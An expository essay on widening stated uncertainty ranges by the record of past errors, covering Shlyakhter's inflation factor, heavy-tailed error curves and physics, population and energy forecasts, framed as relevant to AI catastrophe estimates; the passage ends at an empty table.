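# Widening stated uncertainty ranges by the record of past errors, and what it does to estimates of AI catastrophe

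## Stated ranges, surprises and the simplest correction

People who estimate an unknown quantity often give a range and say how confident they are in it. An engineer might say she is 90% sure that a bridge will cost between 80 and 120 million dollars. Since the 1960s, psychologists, physicists and risk analysts have compared such ranges with the true values found later. In most of the fields they looked at, the true value falls outside the range more often than the stated confidence implies. The simplest correction is to work out how much too narrow past ranges were and widen new ones by that much.

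Several rules use the record of past errors to widen stated ranges. They matter most for rare and very bad events, because the probability of such an event often depends on the far end of a distribution, where a modest change in width can multiply the probability many times. The chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is an estimate of this kind, and nobody has a list of past AI catastrophes to check it against.

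### What a range claims, and how to check it

A stated range is an interval plus the probability that the true value lies inside it. Without the probability, there is almost nothing to check. Even with it, a single outcome is weak evidence, because about one in ten 90% ranges should miss. A proper check therefore requires many ranges, for example counting how many of a hundred 90% ranges turn out to contain the true value. The share expected to contain it is the nominal coverage, here 90%, and the share that did is the actual coverage. A true value that falls outside its range is a surprise, so a hundred good 90% ranges should produce about ten surprises.

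In a classic 1969 laboratory experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to give 50% ranges for quantities they did not know. About a third of the true values fell inside. Later experiments had similar results. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that typically 55–75% of true values fell outside 50% ranges, and 20–45% fell outside 98% ranges, when only 2% should have.

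Scientists mostly shorten their ranges to a value plus or minus a standard error, which is the typical size of the error they expect. *Physical Constants* (Robinson and Zyla, 2026) lists the current constants of physics this way, with the uncertainty of the last digits in parentheses. To turn a standard error into a stated range, someone has to assume a shape for the errors, usually the normal distribution, or bell curve. On a normal curve, 68% of errors are smaller than one standard error, 95% are smaller than 1.96 standard errors and 98% are smaller than 2.33.

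Standard errors also make it possible to compare misses across quantities that have nothing else in common. Take the distance from the old estimate to the true value and divide it by the standard error stated for the old estimate:

x = (true value − old estimate) / stated standard error

The normalised deviation, x, is the difference between a later value and an earlier one, divided by the earlier value's standard error. In 1961 the accepted mass of the electron was 0.510976 MeV, plus or minus 0.000007 (an MeV, a million electronvolts, is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass). By 1990 the value was 0.510999, a difference of 0.000023, so x = 0.000023/0.000007, or about 3.3. The 1961 figure was very accurate by everyday standards, wrong by about one part in 22,000, but its stated uncertainty was a poor guide to its error. On a normal curve, a deviation of 3.3 or more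 in either direction has about one chance in a thousand. The value recommended in 1973, 0.5110034 plus or minus 0.0000014, was too high by 3.1 of its own standard errors.

(Strictly, nobody knows the true mass of the electron. The newer value stands in for it, and has an error too. That matters less than one might fear. Shlyakhter, in *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, works out that if the new measurement is at least four times as precise as the old one, ignoring its error shifts x by only about 3%.)

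### Henrion and Fischhoff's count

The electron example is weak evidence on its own, because anyone who searches the history of physics for embarrassing errors will find some. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) measured how often such errors occur. It compared older reported values of physical constants and particle properties with later, much more accurate ones, and computed a "surprise index", the share of new values more than 2.3 old standard errors from the old value. If the standard errors are correct and the errors are normally distributed, the index should be 2%.

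The surprise index was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties, or about 21 surprises where there should have been 6. That gap is too big to put down to luck if the estimates are even roughly independent. In seven other sets, with 14 to 40 estimates each, the index ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. The low end is weak evidence, since one surprise in a set of 14 already makes 7%, but the index was too high in all seven sets. Well under half of the new values fell inside the 50% ranges that the old standard errors imply, so the middle of the distribution was off too.

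For one of the quantities they examined, the results agreed too well. Experiments comparing the absolute ohm with the ohm kept by the US National Bureau of Standards should give a ratio of one if every calibration is right, and the experimenters knew this. According to *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, their results clustered so tightly around one that, given the stated errors, such agreement had only a 1 in 200 chance of occurring. Too few surprises can therefore be a bad sign as well, because people who know the answer they ought to get may stop looking for mistakes once they get it.

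Careful physicists can understate their errors because some error is systematic. Averaging many readings shrinks random error in a way that statistics can calculate. Systematic error has the same sign in every reading, so averaging does not reduce it, and physicists must estimate its likely size partly by judgement. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, reprinted 2002) gives the example of Robert Millikan's oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge. It turned out 15 years later to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Measuring more oil drops would not have exposed the error. Agreement between experiments does not always help either. Six measurements of a parameter describing a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well before 1973, but the more accurate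 ones made afterwards differ from their average by about seven standard deviations.

Henrion and Fischhoff compared their findings to the overconfidence that psychologists had measured in the laboratory. The comparison seems fair for systematic error, because a physicist estimating it is guessing at the size of something unseen, much as Alpert and Raiffa's subjects were. Others built on Henrion and Fischhoff's count, including Shlyakhter (1994), whose *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* extended the comparison to population and energy projections.

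### The quantile-ratio rule

The simplest correction follows from supposing that the errors are normal and that estimators get only the scale wrong.

Suppose an estimator gives 90% ranges with half-width h, but only 60% of outcomes fall inside them. The central 90% of a normal curve extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the mean, so her ranges imply that her errors have a standard deviation of h/1.645. The central 60% extends only 0.842 standard deviations, so the actual standard deviation of her errors is h/0.842. To contain 90% of outcomes, her ranges need a half-width of 1.645 actual standard deviations, which is 1.645 × h/0.842, or about 1.95h.

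In general:

inflation factor = (normal quantile for nominal coverage) / (normal quantile for actual coverage)

where the quantile for a coverage is the number of standard deviations that the central share of the curve reaches on each side. The engineer's 80 to 120 million, if she belongs to a group whose 90% ranges contained 60% of outcomes, becomes 61 to 139 million. Her group had four times as many surprises as it should have had, and the remedy is not quite a doubling of the width. The table applies the rule to the counts above.

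| Ranges | Nominal coverage | Actual coverage | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa's 50% ranges | 50% | 33% | 1.56 |
| The worked example | 90% | 60% | 1.95 |
| Particle properties, 306 estimates | 98% | 93% | 1.28 |
| Median of the seven further sets | 98% | 86% | 1.58 |
| Worst of the seven | 98% | 43% | 4.10 |

Sampling error in the count carries over into the factor. If the 60% came from 12 hits in 20 ranges, coverage one standard error lower would be 49%, giving a factor of 2.5, and coverage one standard error higher would be 71%, giving a factor of 1.55. Twenty outcomes are enough to show that the ranges are too narrow, but far too few to justify stating the factor to two decimal places, as 1.95.

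In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman proposes applying the rule to one's own guesses. He worries that people who have read that ranges are too narrow may already have widened theirs, so widening them again would overshoot. He therefore suggests first writing down a range that seems merely reasonable, without thinking about coverage, and assuming that such ranges contain the truth a third of the time. To turn it into a 50% range, he multiplies its width by 0.67/0.43, or 1.56, which he rounds to 1.5. For quantities that can only be positive, he does the multiplication on a logarithmic scale.

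He tried the correction on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady, which he guessed was between 20,000 and 100,000 yards. The midpoint on the log scale is about 45,000, and each end lies a factor of 2.25 away from it. Making the range 1.5 times as wide on the log scale means raising that factor to the power 1.5, which gives about 3.4 and a 50% range of 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure was 89,214, inside his original range. He notes that he hadn't needed to widen it, though one case is little evidence either way. A commenter on the post describes a rating service for tournament players that arrived at the same factor by trial and error. Its organisers used to imagine the best and worst newcomers they expected and take a sixth of the gap as the standard deviation, which failed. Taking a quarter of the gap, which makes the standard deviation 1.5 times as large,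 worked well.

### Two assumptions

The quantile-ratio rule requires knowing the shape of the errors. Testing an assumed bell curve takes two figures from the same record, because a single coverage figure cannot show whether ranges miss too often because the curve is too narrow or because the errors do not follow a bell curve. Bailey (2018), in *Why outliers are good for science*, found that 35% of the differences between measurements of Newton's gravitational constant and the official value exceeded two standard errors, against an expected 5%. The rule would correct this by widening the ranges by a factor of about 2.1. If width were the only fault, the widened normal curve would leave about 2% of the differences beyond five of the original standard errors, but Bailey counted 17%. Bailey says gravity is an extreme case, but Shlyakhter also reports a very poor fit when he stretches a normal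 curve over his own data. The usual response is to change the curve's shape as well as its width.

The rule also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. This is harder to test, and it can fail in either direction. Estimators may improve, which would make the factor too large. *Hubble tensions* (2022), a statistical history of 163 published values of the rate at which the universe expands, attributes the far too small uncertainties before about 2000 to authors who usually ignored systematic error and who estimated their errors instead of comparing independent methods. Around the turn of the century, authors began to make such comparisons and to give separate, conservative figures for systematic error. A factor computed from the older values would therefore correct the newer ones for habits their authors had at least partly dropped. The new question may instead be harder than anything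 in the record, which would make the factor too small.

It also matters whose errors went into the record. Alpert and Raiffa warned against simply telling people to widen their ranges, because the results varied so much between questions and between people. Hammitt and Shlyakhter point to weather forecasters, who make many similar forecasts, learn the outcomes quickly, and are well calibrated. Widening their temperature ranges by a factor of 1.95 would make good forecasts vague.

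### Ranges, probabilities, and ranges around probabilities

The ranges discussed so far are for quantities, such as a mass or a cost. Forecasts of catastrophe usually take another form, so the correction has to be modified before it can be applied to them.

Suppose the engineer says that the bridge has a 5% chance of failing within fifty years. A single probability has no width to multiply. Whether or not the bridge fails, the outcome won't show that 5% was wrong. We can check the number by gathering many events that similar forecasters put at 5% and seeing whether about one in twenty happened. If one in ten did, the correction is to raise the probability itself.

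Or suppose she says that the chance of failure is between 1% and 10%. We can't simply multiply the width of this range by 1.95, because nobody observes the probability itself, only whether the bridge stands or falls. Without surprises to count, we can't calculate the actual coverage, so the quantile-ratio rule has no divisor. Someone would first have to supply a stand-in for the true probability, such as the failure rate in a large class of similar bridges or a later, much better informed estimate. The physicists used later estimates in this way for their constants.

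Widening a range also changes any probability calculated from it. If the engineer's errors are normal, her range of 80 to 120 million implies a 0.7% chance that the bridge will cost more than 130 million. Widening the range by a factor of 1.95 raises that chance to 10%. If she had stated the 0.7% directly, with no distribution behind it, we could not correct it this way.

Widening a range can also produce impossible probabilities. The range from 1% to 10% has its middle at 5.5% and a half-width of 4.5 points, so multiplying the half-width by 1.95 gives a range from about −3% to 14%. The standard solution is to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20, 1% has −4.60 and 0.1% has −6.91. Probabilities above 50% mirror these, so 90% has +2.20. Any number on this scale converts back to a probability between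 0 and 1. The scale also spreads out probabilities near zero, so going from 1% to 2% covers 0.70 units of log-odds, while going from 50% to 51% covers 0.04.

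## Shlyakhter's inflation factor

The quantile-ratio rule multiplies every range by the same number, which would be right if all estimators understated their errors to the same degree. Alexander Shlyakhter, a nuclear physicist who turned to risk analysis, let the degree vary from one estimate to the next. If some standard errors are about right and others are far too small, large errors are much more common than under a bell curve with the same central width. He described this variation with a single number, u, which anyone with a record of past errors can estimate and convert into an inflation factor.

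*Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development* (Shlyakhter and Kammen, 1992) traces the idea to A. P. Bukhvostov of the Leningrad Nuclear Physics Institute. In 1973 Bukhvostov compared 181 properties of elementary particles from a 1964 compilation with 1972 values that were at least four times as precise. Some of the new values differed from the old by more than five of the old standard errors, which has a probability of less than one in a million under a normal distribution. The share of deviations larger than x old standard errors fell roughly as e^(−x).

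### From a wrong standard error to a heavy tail

Suppose that a physicist's errors really do follow a normal curve around the true value, but that its standard deviation isn't the one she stated. Write t for the ratio between the two:

t = actual standard error / stated standard error

If t is 1, her stated error was right, and if t is 3, it was three times too small. The chance of a miss of more than four stated standard errors is 0.006% at t = 1. It rises to 4.6% at t = 2, where four stated standard errors are only two actual ones, and to 18% at t = 3.

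Nobody knows t for a particular estimate, so Shlyakhter gives it a probability distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on 1:

f(t) = √(2/π) × (1/u) × exp(−(t − 1)²/2u²) for t > 1, and 0 otherwise

The width of this half-normal curve is u. At u = 0, every stated error is correct. At u = 1, the actual errors average 1.8 times the stated ones, and one in twenty is about three times as large or more. At u = 3, the actual errors average 3.4 times the stated ones.

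The last step is to average over t. If S(x) is the share of normalised deviations larger than x in either direction, and Z is a standard normal variable, then

S(x) = ∫ f(t) × P(|Z| > x/t) dt

This compound curve is the ordinary normal curve at u = 0, and its tail is close to exponential when u is about 1 or more. A large deviation is more likely when t is large, but large values of t are rare. The first effect contributes a factor of exp(−x²/2t²), which rises with t, and the second contributes, for large t, a factor of roughly exp(−t²/2u²), which falls. Their product is largest at t² = ux, where it is roughly exp(−x/u). Each further standard error therefore cuts the probability by about the same proportion, whereas on a normal curve each one cuts it by more than the last.

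For quick work Shlyakhter offers an approximation, which he recommends for u of at least 1 and x of at least 3:

S(x) ≈ exp(−x/(0.7u + 0.6))

At u = 1 and x = 4, the approximation gives 4.6%, and integrating the full formula numerically gives 4.4%. The approximation is less accurate further out. At x = 6 it gives 1.0%, while the integral gives 0.76%. That difference matters when estimating small probabilities, but it is tiny compared with the difference between either figure and the normal curve's two in a billion.

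The integral also shows where the large misses come from. At u = 1, about a third of estimates have a t above 2. These account for roughly half of the misses beyond two stated standard errors and about four fifths of those beyond four. Misses in the far tail therefore come mostly from people who badly misjudged their errors, rather than from people who judged them well and were unlucky.

The half-normal shape is a modeling choice, and Shlyakhter and Kammen remarked in their 1992 version that a gamma or lognormal distribution might fit as well. That version cut t off at 0, which allowed for some estimators being too cautious. In *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events* (1993), they moved the cutoff to 1 because they considered underconfidence highly improbable. Most of the records fit that assumption, but it means the rule can only widen a range. A forecaster who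 habitually overstated her uncertainty would get u = 0 and no correction.

### The records, and the values of u

Shlyakhter's 1994 paper has three main sets of physical measurements, in which an early value of each quantity is paired with the most recent one. There are 79 pairs for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of excited atomic nuclei, and 76 for neutron scattering lengths, which describe how strongly a nucleus deflects slow neutrons. Between 15% and 30% of the deviations exceeded two standard errors, compared with 5% under a normal curve, and about 5% exceeded four. The compound curve with u = 1 gives 25% and 4.4%, so it fits the data well at both thresholds.

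One of the records comes from routine work, which is useful because physicists at the frontier may be unusual people. The plant at Fernald, Ohio, processed uranium for American weapons until 1989. Lawyers later asked for a second measurement of uranium in soil samples from around the plant, to see whether the first would stand up in court. This produced about 200 pairs of measurements, covering three isotopes, and the errors had much the same distribution as those in nuclear physics. One source of uncertainty that the first laboratory had overlooked, according to Shlyakhter, was how completely its chemical procedure leached the uranium out of the soil.

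In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) uses measurements of the neutron's lifetime to check whether physicists learn to state their errors better. Successive measurements came closer to the value accepted in 1990, but their stated errors shrank about as fast, so the normalised deviations did not decline, and many still exceeded two standard errors. The neutron's lifetime is only one quantity with a short history, and astronomers measuring the expansion of the universe do seem to have become better at stating their errors.

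Projections of population and energy use did worse. In the early 1970s, the United Nations published low, medium and high projections of the 1985 populations of 164 countries. It didn't state the probability that the true figure would fall between low and high, so Shlyakhter assumed 68%, which makes half the range equal to one standard error. With that assumption, he got a u of about 3. For 37 industrialised countries, where the statistics are better, the errors were only slightly smaller relative to the projected ranges.

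Shlyakhter's energy data come from the *Annual Energy Outlook*, a set of projections by the US Department of Energy. The editions of 1983, 1985 and 1987 each projected energy production or consumption in 1990 for between 177 and 185 sectors of the economy, and a curve with u = 3.4 fitted the errors. The 1987 projections looked only three years ahead and were somewhat more accurate than those of 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the normalised deviations were about the same. Adding sectors together did not help either, although one would expect errors to cancel in a total. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, also tried triangular distributions, which forecasters like because they are easy to specify. These did even worse than the normal curve, because a triangular distribution gives no probability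 to values beyond its endpoints.

| Record | Cases kept | u |
|---|---|---|
| Particle masses and lifetimes | 79 pairs | about 1 |
| Nuclear magnetic moments | 185 pairs | about 1 |
| Neutron scattering lengths | 76 pairs | about 1 |
| Uranium in soil at Fernald | about 200 pairs | about 1 |
| UN population projections for 1985 | 114 or 133 countries | about 3 |
| US energy projections for 1990 | 135, 135 and 130 sectors | 3.4 |

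The value of u depends on what produced the range (one agency's low and high scenarios, or the disagreement of many groups) at least as much as on the subject. In the 1992 paper, Shlyakhter and Kammen took 69 projections of US energy demand in the year 2000, made by government agencies, environmentalists and people in the power industry, and got a u of about 1, which is close to the figure for measurements and well below the 3 found for other forecasts. They used the spread among forecasters writing at about the same time as the stated error, and this spread was large because the forecasters disagreed a lot. They had no outcome to compare with, so they used the average of eight projections from 1990 as the truth. If forecasters in 1990 shared some mistakes with their predecessors, that would make the old projections look better than they were.

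### The factors, and why they grow

The inflation factor for a given u is the x that leaves 5% of the compound curve outside ±x, divided by 1.96, the corresponding value for the normal curve. At u = 3, x is about 8.2, so a 95% range needs to be a little over four times as wide. The table below gives Shlyakhter and Kammen's published 95% factors. The 99% factors are the x values from the approximation divided by 2.58, the normal curve's value at that level.

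| u | Factor for a 95% range | Factor for a 99% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 6.1 |

The second digit of the 95% factors is unreliable because the factors were read off a graph. Integrating the formula gives a value closer to 2.0 at u = 1. For 99% ranges, it gives factors of 2.2 at u = 1 and 5.0 at u = 3.

Under the quantile-ratio rule the same factor applies at every confidence level. Here it grows, because the two curves thin out at different speeds. Going from 95% to 99% means cutting the share left outside by a factor of five. On a normal curve that takes 31% more width, from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors. On an exponential curve the width is proportional to the logarithm of the share left outside, so the same step takes 54% more. The ratio between the widths keeps rising as the confidence level rises, without any upper limit. (In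 terms of t, a 50% range only has to cope with typical estimators, while a 99% range has to cope with the ones who were wrong by a factor of three or four.)

For the engineer's bridge, the two rules give nearly the same 90% range. The quantile-ratio rule widened hers to 61 to 139 million dollars. The compound curve at u = 1 widens a 90% range by a factor of 1.86, which makes hers 63 to 137 million. But the chance that the bridge costs more than 180 million is 0.04% under the stretched normal curve and 0.23% under the compound curve, about six times as high. The shape of the tail therefore matters much more for estimating the probability of a disaster than for setting a 90% range.

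### Widening a new estimate

Shlyakhter starts with a set of old estimates that have stated uncertainties and known outcomes and are as similar as possible to the new one, and computes x for each. He plots the share of deviations larger than each x alongside the compound curves and chooses the u that fits best. He then multiplies the new range by the factor for that u at the desired confidence level. If the central estimate isn't in the middle of the range, he multiplies the distance to each end separately.

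Shlyakhter and Kammen apply this method to the UN's projection of France's population in 2005. The UN's central projection was 58.9 million, with a range of about 58.0 to 59.7 million. They treated this as a 95% range and took u = 3 from the record of population projections. The distance from the central projection to each end then grows by a factor of 4.1, which widens the range to 55.2 to 62.1 million. France's 1985 population had already differed from its projection by 5.3 standard errors.

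Benzene in soil is a harder case, because the answer is a small probability calculated by multiplying several uncertain quantities. Shlyakhter takes an existing model of the extra lifetime risk of cancer to children who swallow contaminated soil. The risk is proportional to the concentration of benzene, the amount of soil swallowed per day, the number of days of exposure and the potency of benzene as a carcinogen, and inversely proportional to body weight. Concentration, soil intake and potency have lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so he applies the correction to the logarithms, using t to stretch their standard deviations. He then draws values at random a thousand times for each of several values of u and looks at the upper end of the resulting risks.

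With no correction, Shlyakhter's inputs give a 95th percentile of about 1.4 in a billion. At u = 1 it is close to 8.8 in a billion, about six times higher. An older, cruder method, setting each uncertain quantity at its own pessimistic 95% limit and multiplying, also gives 8.8 in a billion. Shlyakhter says this agreement is a coincidence and that the crude method won't always be cautious enough. He adds that a higher u would be needed if errors in lifetime exposure resemble those in population and energy projections. At u = 3 the same inputs give about 480 in a billion, roughly 350 times the uncorrected figure. The increase is so large because widening a range on a logarithmic scale multiplies its upper limit, so a value of u that has a moderate effect on population projections can have an enormous effect on a risk estimate.

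Part of the spread in the benzene example is real variation rather than error. Some soil contains more benzene than other soil, and some children swallow more of it. If careful sampling has established how much these things vary, there is no error to justify widening the spread. Shlyakhter accepts this, noting that u will be small where variability is dominant and well known. He still applies one u to all the lognormal quantities, which he presents as a simplification.

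The most dramatic example is a projection of sea-level rise. The climate scientist J. Oerlemans had projected a rise of 33 cm by 2050, plus or minus 32 cm, and Shlyakhter asks how likely a rise of more than 150 cm would be. He gets about five in a million on the normal curve and 1.8% on the compound curve with u = 1, which is 3,400 times as high. That ratio depends heavily on the standard error, which was about 26 cm in the curve that Shlyakhter and Kammen fitted to Oerlemans' calculation. With the published 32 cm, the normal curve gives about 130 in a million and the compound curve 3%, a ratio of about 230. This modest change in the stated error raised the uncorrected probability by a factor of more than 20 and the corrected one by a factor of less than 2. The corrected estimate's lower sensitivity is probably a better argument for the correction than the size of the ratio.

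Widening can also weaken the evidence for a danger. Shlyakhter applies the same curves to studies of leukaemia among people who work near strong electromagnetic fields. One study found three times the usual rate among electricians, with a 95% range from 1.3 to 7.0. On the logarithmic scale, this result is 2.56 standard errors from no effect, and one at least that far away should occur by chance about 1% of the time. If epidemiologists misjudge their errors as physicists do, with u = 1, it should occur about 15% of the time. Shlyakhter doesn't dismiss the finding, because epidemiologists can argue that most of their hidden errors push results towards no effect.

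Shlyakhter says the analyst should first work out the uncertainty by a standard method and apply the factor only at the end. She should state the factor openly, so that a reader who disagrees with it can divide it out. This guards against widening the range twice. He would often prefer the experts to include the factor themselves. He concedes that a default factor ignores the merits of the particular study, so a careful study's range is widened by the same factor as a careless one's. He defends it as a fallback for when nobody can question the experts about each study.

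### What he left out, and which way it moves u

The factors depend on several decisions about the data, and the largest of them push u in the same direction, down.

Shlyakhter's estimate of u depends on reading the projections' ranges as 68% ranges. He describes the low and high scenarios as an envelope that forecasters believe will include most of the possible outcomes, which could mean 68% or 95%. If he had read the old ranges as 95% ranges, the standard errors would have been half as large, every deviation twice as large, and u higher. In the 1992 paper, he and Kammen read the population ranges as 50% ranges, which makes the deviations smaller than under the 68% reading, and they still got a u of about 3. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the 1992 version of the model also allowed t to fall below 1, which requires a larger u to fit a given set of errors. The two differences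 therefore have opposite effects on u.

If we treated the old and new ranges as having the same confidence level, the choice of level would largely cancel out, because a higher level gives a larger u but a smaller standard error to multiply. For France, Shlyakhter and Kammen treated the old projections as 68% ranges and the new ones as 95% ranges, to allow for the "(hopefully) improved reliability" of recent forecasts. Treating both as 68% ranges would make the final 95% range roughly twice as wide, running from about 51.5 to 65.3 million.

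Multiplying the old projections' ranges by their factor of 4.1 would have made them contain about 78% of the outcomes on the u = 3 curve, well short of 95%. The outcome for France would still have fallen outside its range, because 5.3 is more than 4.1. For the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, Shlyakhter goes further and treats the spread of climate models as a 99% range. Even so, with u = 1 the level of warming that has a 1% chance of being exceeded rises from 5°C to more than 10°C.

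For measurements and populations, Shlyakhter kept only deviations smaller than ten standard errors, to exclude blunders. This seems to do little harm in the physical data, since he reports that the distribution of the remaining errors was stable when he varied the cut-off. But he also cites an estimate that 5–10% of the entries in routine scientific data sets are gross errors. If new measurements contain as many, and the widened ranges around them miss the true values, nominal 95% ranges will contain only 86–90% of the true values.

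The population data lost much more. The 1992 and 1993 papers keep 133 of the 164 countries, and the 1994 paper keeps 114 under nominally the same rule. None of them explains the difference. Leaving out another 19 countries lowers u if their errors were large, but u is about 3 in both versions, perhaps because a value read off a graph by eye is too imprecise to show the change.

Suppose the curve with u = 3 fits the countries Shlyakhter kept. Treating the old ranges as 68% ranges and applying the full correction would extend them to 8.2 standard errors each way. They would then contain 95% of the 133 outcomes he kept, or about 126, but none of the 31 he dropped, which lie more than ten standard errors out. Coverage would therefore be 126 of 164, or 77%, and 66% in the 114-country version, even though the correction was designed to produce 95% ranges and was derived from the same record.

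Whether that is damning depends on why the forecasts for the 31 countries were so far off. Shlyakhter and Kammen mention unreliable censuses and governments that misreported their populations for political reasons. If the 1985 figure was false, the forecaster can't be blamed for missing it, and dropping the country is correct. They also mention refugees crossing between small countries in wartime, and deviations of up to 300 standard errors. Shlyakhter describes cases like these as the use of a wrong model. That is reasonable, but a forecaster in 1972 couldn't have known which countries would turn out to have the wrong model, and the factor is supposed to allow for unsuspected errors.

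In the energy data he omitted about a quarter of the sectors each time: 47 of 182 for the 1983 projections, 50 of 185 for 1985 and 47 of 177 for 1987. Both his 1993 report and his 1994 chapter give the cut-off as 100 standard errors, ten times the limit for populations. This is strange, because on the curve he fitted to the remaining sectors, only about 3% of deviations exceed even 10. Deviations would have to be rare between 10 and 100 standard errors, yet exceed 100 in a quarter of all sectors. Very narrow ranges might explain this, since the low and high projections coincided exactly in some sectors and may have been nearly equal in others. A misprint for 10 would also explain it. With either cut-off, a range widened to contain 95% of the sectors he kept would have contained about 70% of all the sectors.

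The data support the exponential shape over only part of the range. For the physical measurements, a formal test does not reject an exponential distribution when Shlyakhter leaves out deviations of four standard errors or more. He gets better fits by treating positive and negative errors separately, and he also considers power-law distributions, which have still heavier tails. At u = 1, the 95% factor depends on the curve at 3.9 standard errors, just inside the tested region, and the 99% factor depends on it at 5.7, outside that region. At u = 3, the 99% factor depends on the curve at nearly 13 standard errors, further out than any population error he kept.

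## Heavy-tailed error distributions in place of the normal curve

There are two ways to correct a normal curve that gives too little probability to large errors. Stretching the curve multiplies every distance from the centre by the same number and keeps the thin tails. Changing its shape moves probability into the tails and can leave the middle roughly as it was. Shlyakhter's compound curve does some of each.

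Either repair can be tuned to leave 5% of errors beyond 1.96 standard errors, as all the curves in the table below do. The tails of a Student-t curve depend on a number ν (nu), and the Cauchy curve is the Student-t curve with ν = 1.

| Shape, scaled to leave 5% beyond 1.96 standard errors | Share beyond 5 | Share beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 7 × 10²² |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 2 million |
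| Exponential | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 4 million |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 480 |
| Cauchy | 1 in 51 | 1 in 100 |

The curve with ν = 2 puts about 14,000 times as much probability beyond five standard errors as the normal curve does. The curve with ν = 10 has less probability in its tails than the exponential curve at five standard errors, but more at ten. Every Student-t curve eventually overtakes the exponential, because an exponential tail shrinks by the same proportion with each further standard error, while a Student-t tail shrinks by about the same proportion only with each doubling of the distance.

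Hanson (2007), in *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics*, examined 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five unstable particles, including the neutron and the muon. He computed each measurement's normalised deviation from the value in the standard reference tables. The middle half of these deviations spanned 1.83 standard errors, compared with 1.35 for a normal curve, so judging by the middle half, the stated errors were too small by a factor of about 1.4. But the root-mean-square deviation, which depends mostly on the largest misses, was about 1.9 times what it would have been if the stated errors were right and normally distributed, so widening a normal curve by a single factor cannot fit both results.

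Hanson then fitted a Student-t curve and got ν = 2.6 ± 0.9. The data favoured it over a normal curve of adjustable width by more than 50,000 to 1. Much of that support came from one measurement of the neutron's lifetime, which was 9.5 stated errors from the reference value. Without it the odds fall to 42 to 1, which is still good evidence.

### How the spread of widths sets the tail

The Student-t curve, like Shlyakhter's, is an average of normal curves with different values of t, the ratio of the actual to the stated standard error. (The t in "Student-t" is unrelated.) The shape of the tail depends on how common very large ratios are.

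Shlyakhter's half-normal distribution makes them extremely rare, hence his exponential tail. Hanson follows a derivation by Dose and von der Linden that works with ω = 1/t² and gives it a gamma distribution with a mean of 1:

p(ω) ∝ ω^(a − 1) × exp(−aω)

For a given ω, the density of a normalised deviation x is proportional to √ω × exp(−ωx²/2). Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over ω leaves something proportional to (a + x²/2)^(−(a + 1/2)). With ν = 2a, that is a Student-t curve. Adding a scale σ, and the constants that make the total probability 1, gives the full density:

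S(x) = Γ((ν + 1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) × √(νπ) × σ) × (1 + (x/σ)²/ν)^(−(ν + 1)/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The scale σ sets the width of the middle, and ν, the number of degrees of freedom, sets the weight of the tails. Far from the centre, the share of errors beyond x falls as x^(−ν), so doubling the distance cuts the share to a quarter at ν = 2 and to an eighth at ν = 3. The distribution approaches the normal curve as ν grows. It has no finite variance at ν = 2 or below, and at ν = 1 even the mean doesn't exist. It is named after "Student", the pseudonym of W. S. Gosset, whose employer, the Guinness brewery, did not let him publish under his own name.

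The two models differ widely in how often and how far estimators misstate their errors. In Shlyakhter's model with u = 1, about one estimate in twenty has an actual error more than three times the stated one, and practically none has an error more than ten times as large. In the Student-t model with ν = 2 and σ = 1, the proportions are about one in ten and one in a hundred. At ν = 2, more than a third of estimators overstate their errors, which Shlyakhter's later version rules out.

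Lévy stable curves are a third candidate, and Shlyakhter thought them more promising than his own exponential. He pictured the total error as a sum of many separate errors of every size, from negligible slips to the use of a wrong model. Such a sum tends to a normal curve only if large errors are rare enough. Suppose that errors ten times as large occur a hundred times less often, or more rarely still. Then the sum is normal. If they occur only ten times less often, the sum follows a Cauchy curve, and the cases between give the rest of this part of the Lévy family. Its parameter α runs up to 2, where the curve is normal. (A Lévy curve is also a mixture of normal curves, in which t² itself follows a one-sided stable distribution.)

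A Lévy curve is normal when α = 2. When α is below 2, the share of errors beyond x falls as x^(−α), so the tail is heavier than x^(−2). The tail of a Student-t curve can have any exponent, so a record whose tail falls as x^(−3) would fit a Student-t curve but no Lévy curve.

### Bailey's 41,000 measurements

Hanson's 99 measurements and Shlyakhter's few hundred pairs are too few to show much about errors larger than five or ten standard errors. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) uses about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. They include 5,580 results from medical trials, 8,469 from particle physics and 12,380 from nuclear physics. The remaining 14,097 come from interlaboratory tests, in which several laboratories measure the same thing, such as the carbon-14 age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results.

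Most of these quantities have no accepted true value that is independent of the measurements, so Bailey compared the measurements with one another. For each pair he computed

z = |first value − second value| / √(first error² + second error²)

Two laboratories that report 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 differ by 20, with a combined standard error of 5, so z = 4. If all the stated errors were accurate and normally distributed, 95% of pairs would have a z below 1.96. The table shows his results, with the fitted ν for each field. The last column gives an inflation factor, which is the half-width needed to hold 95% of differences divided by 1.96.

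| Data | ν | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 | Standard errors needed to hold 95% | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
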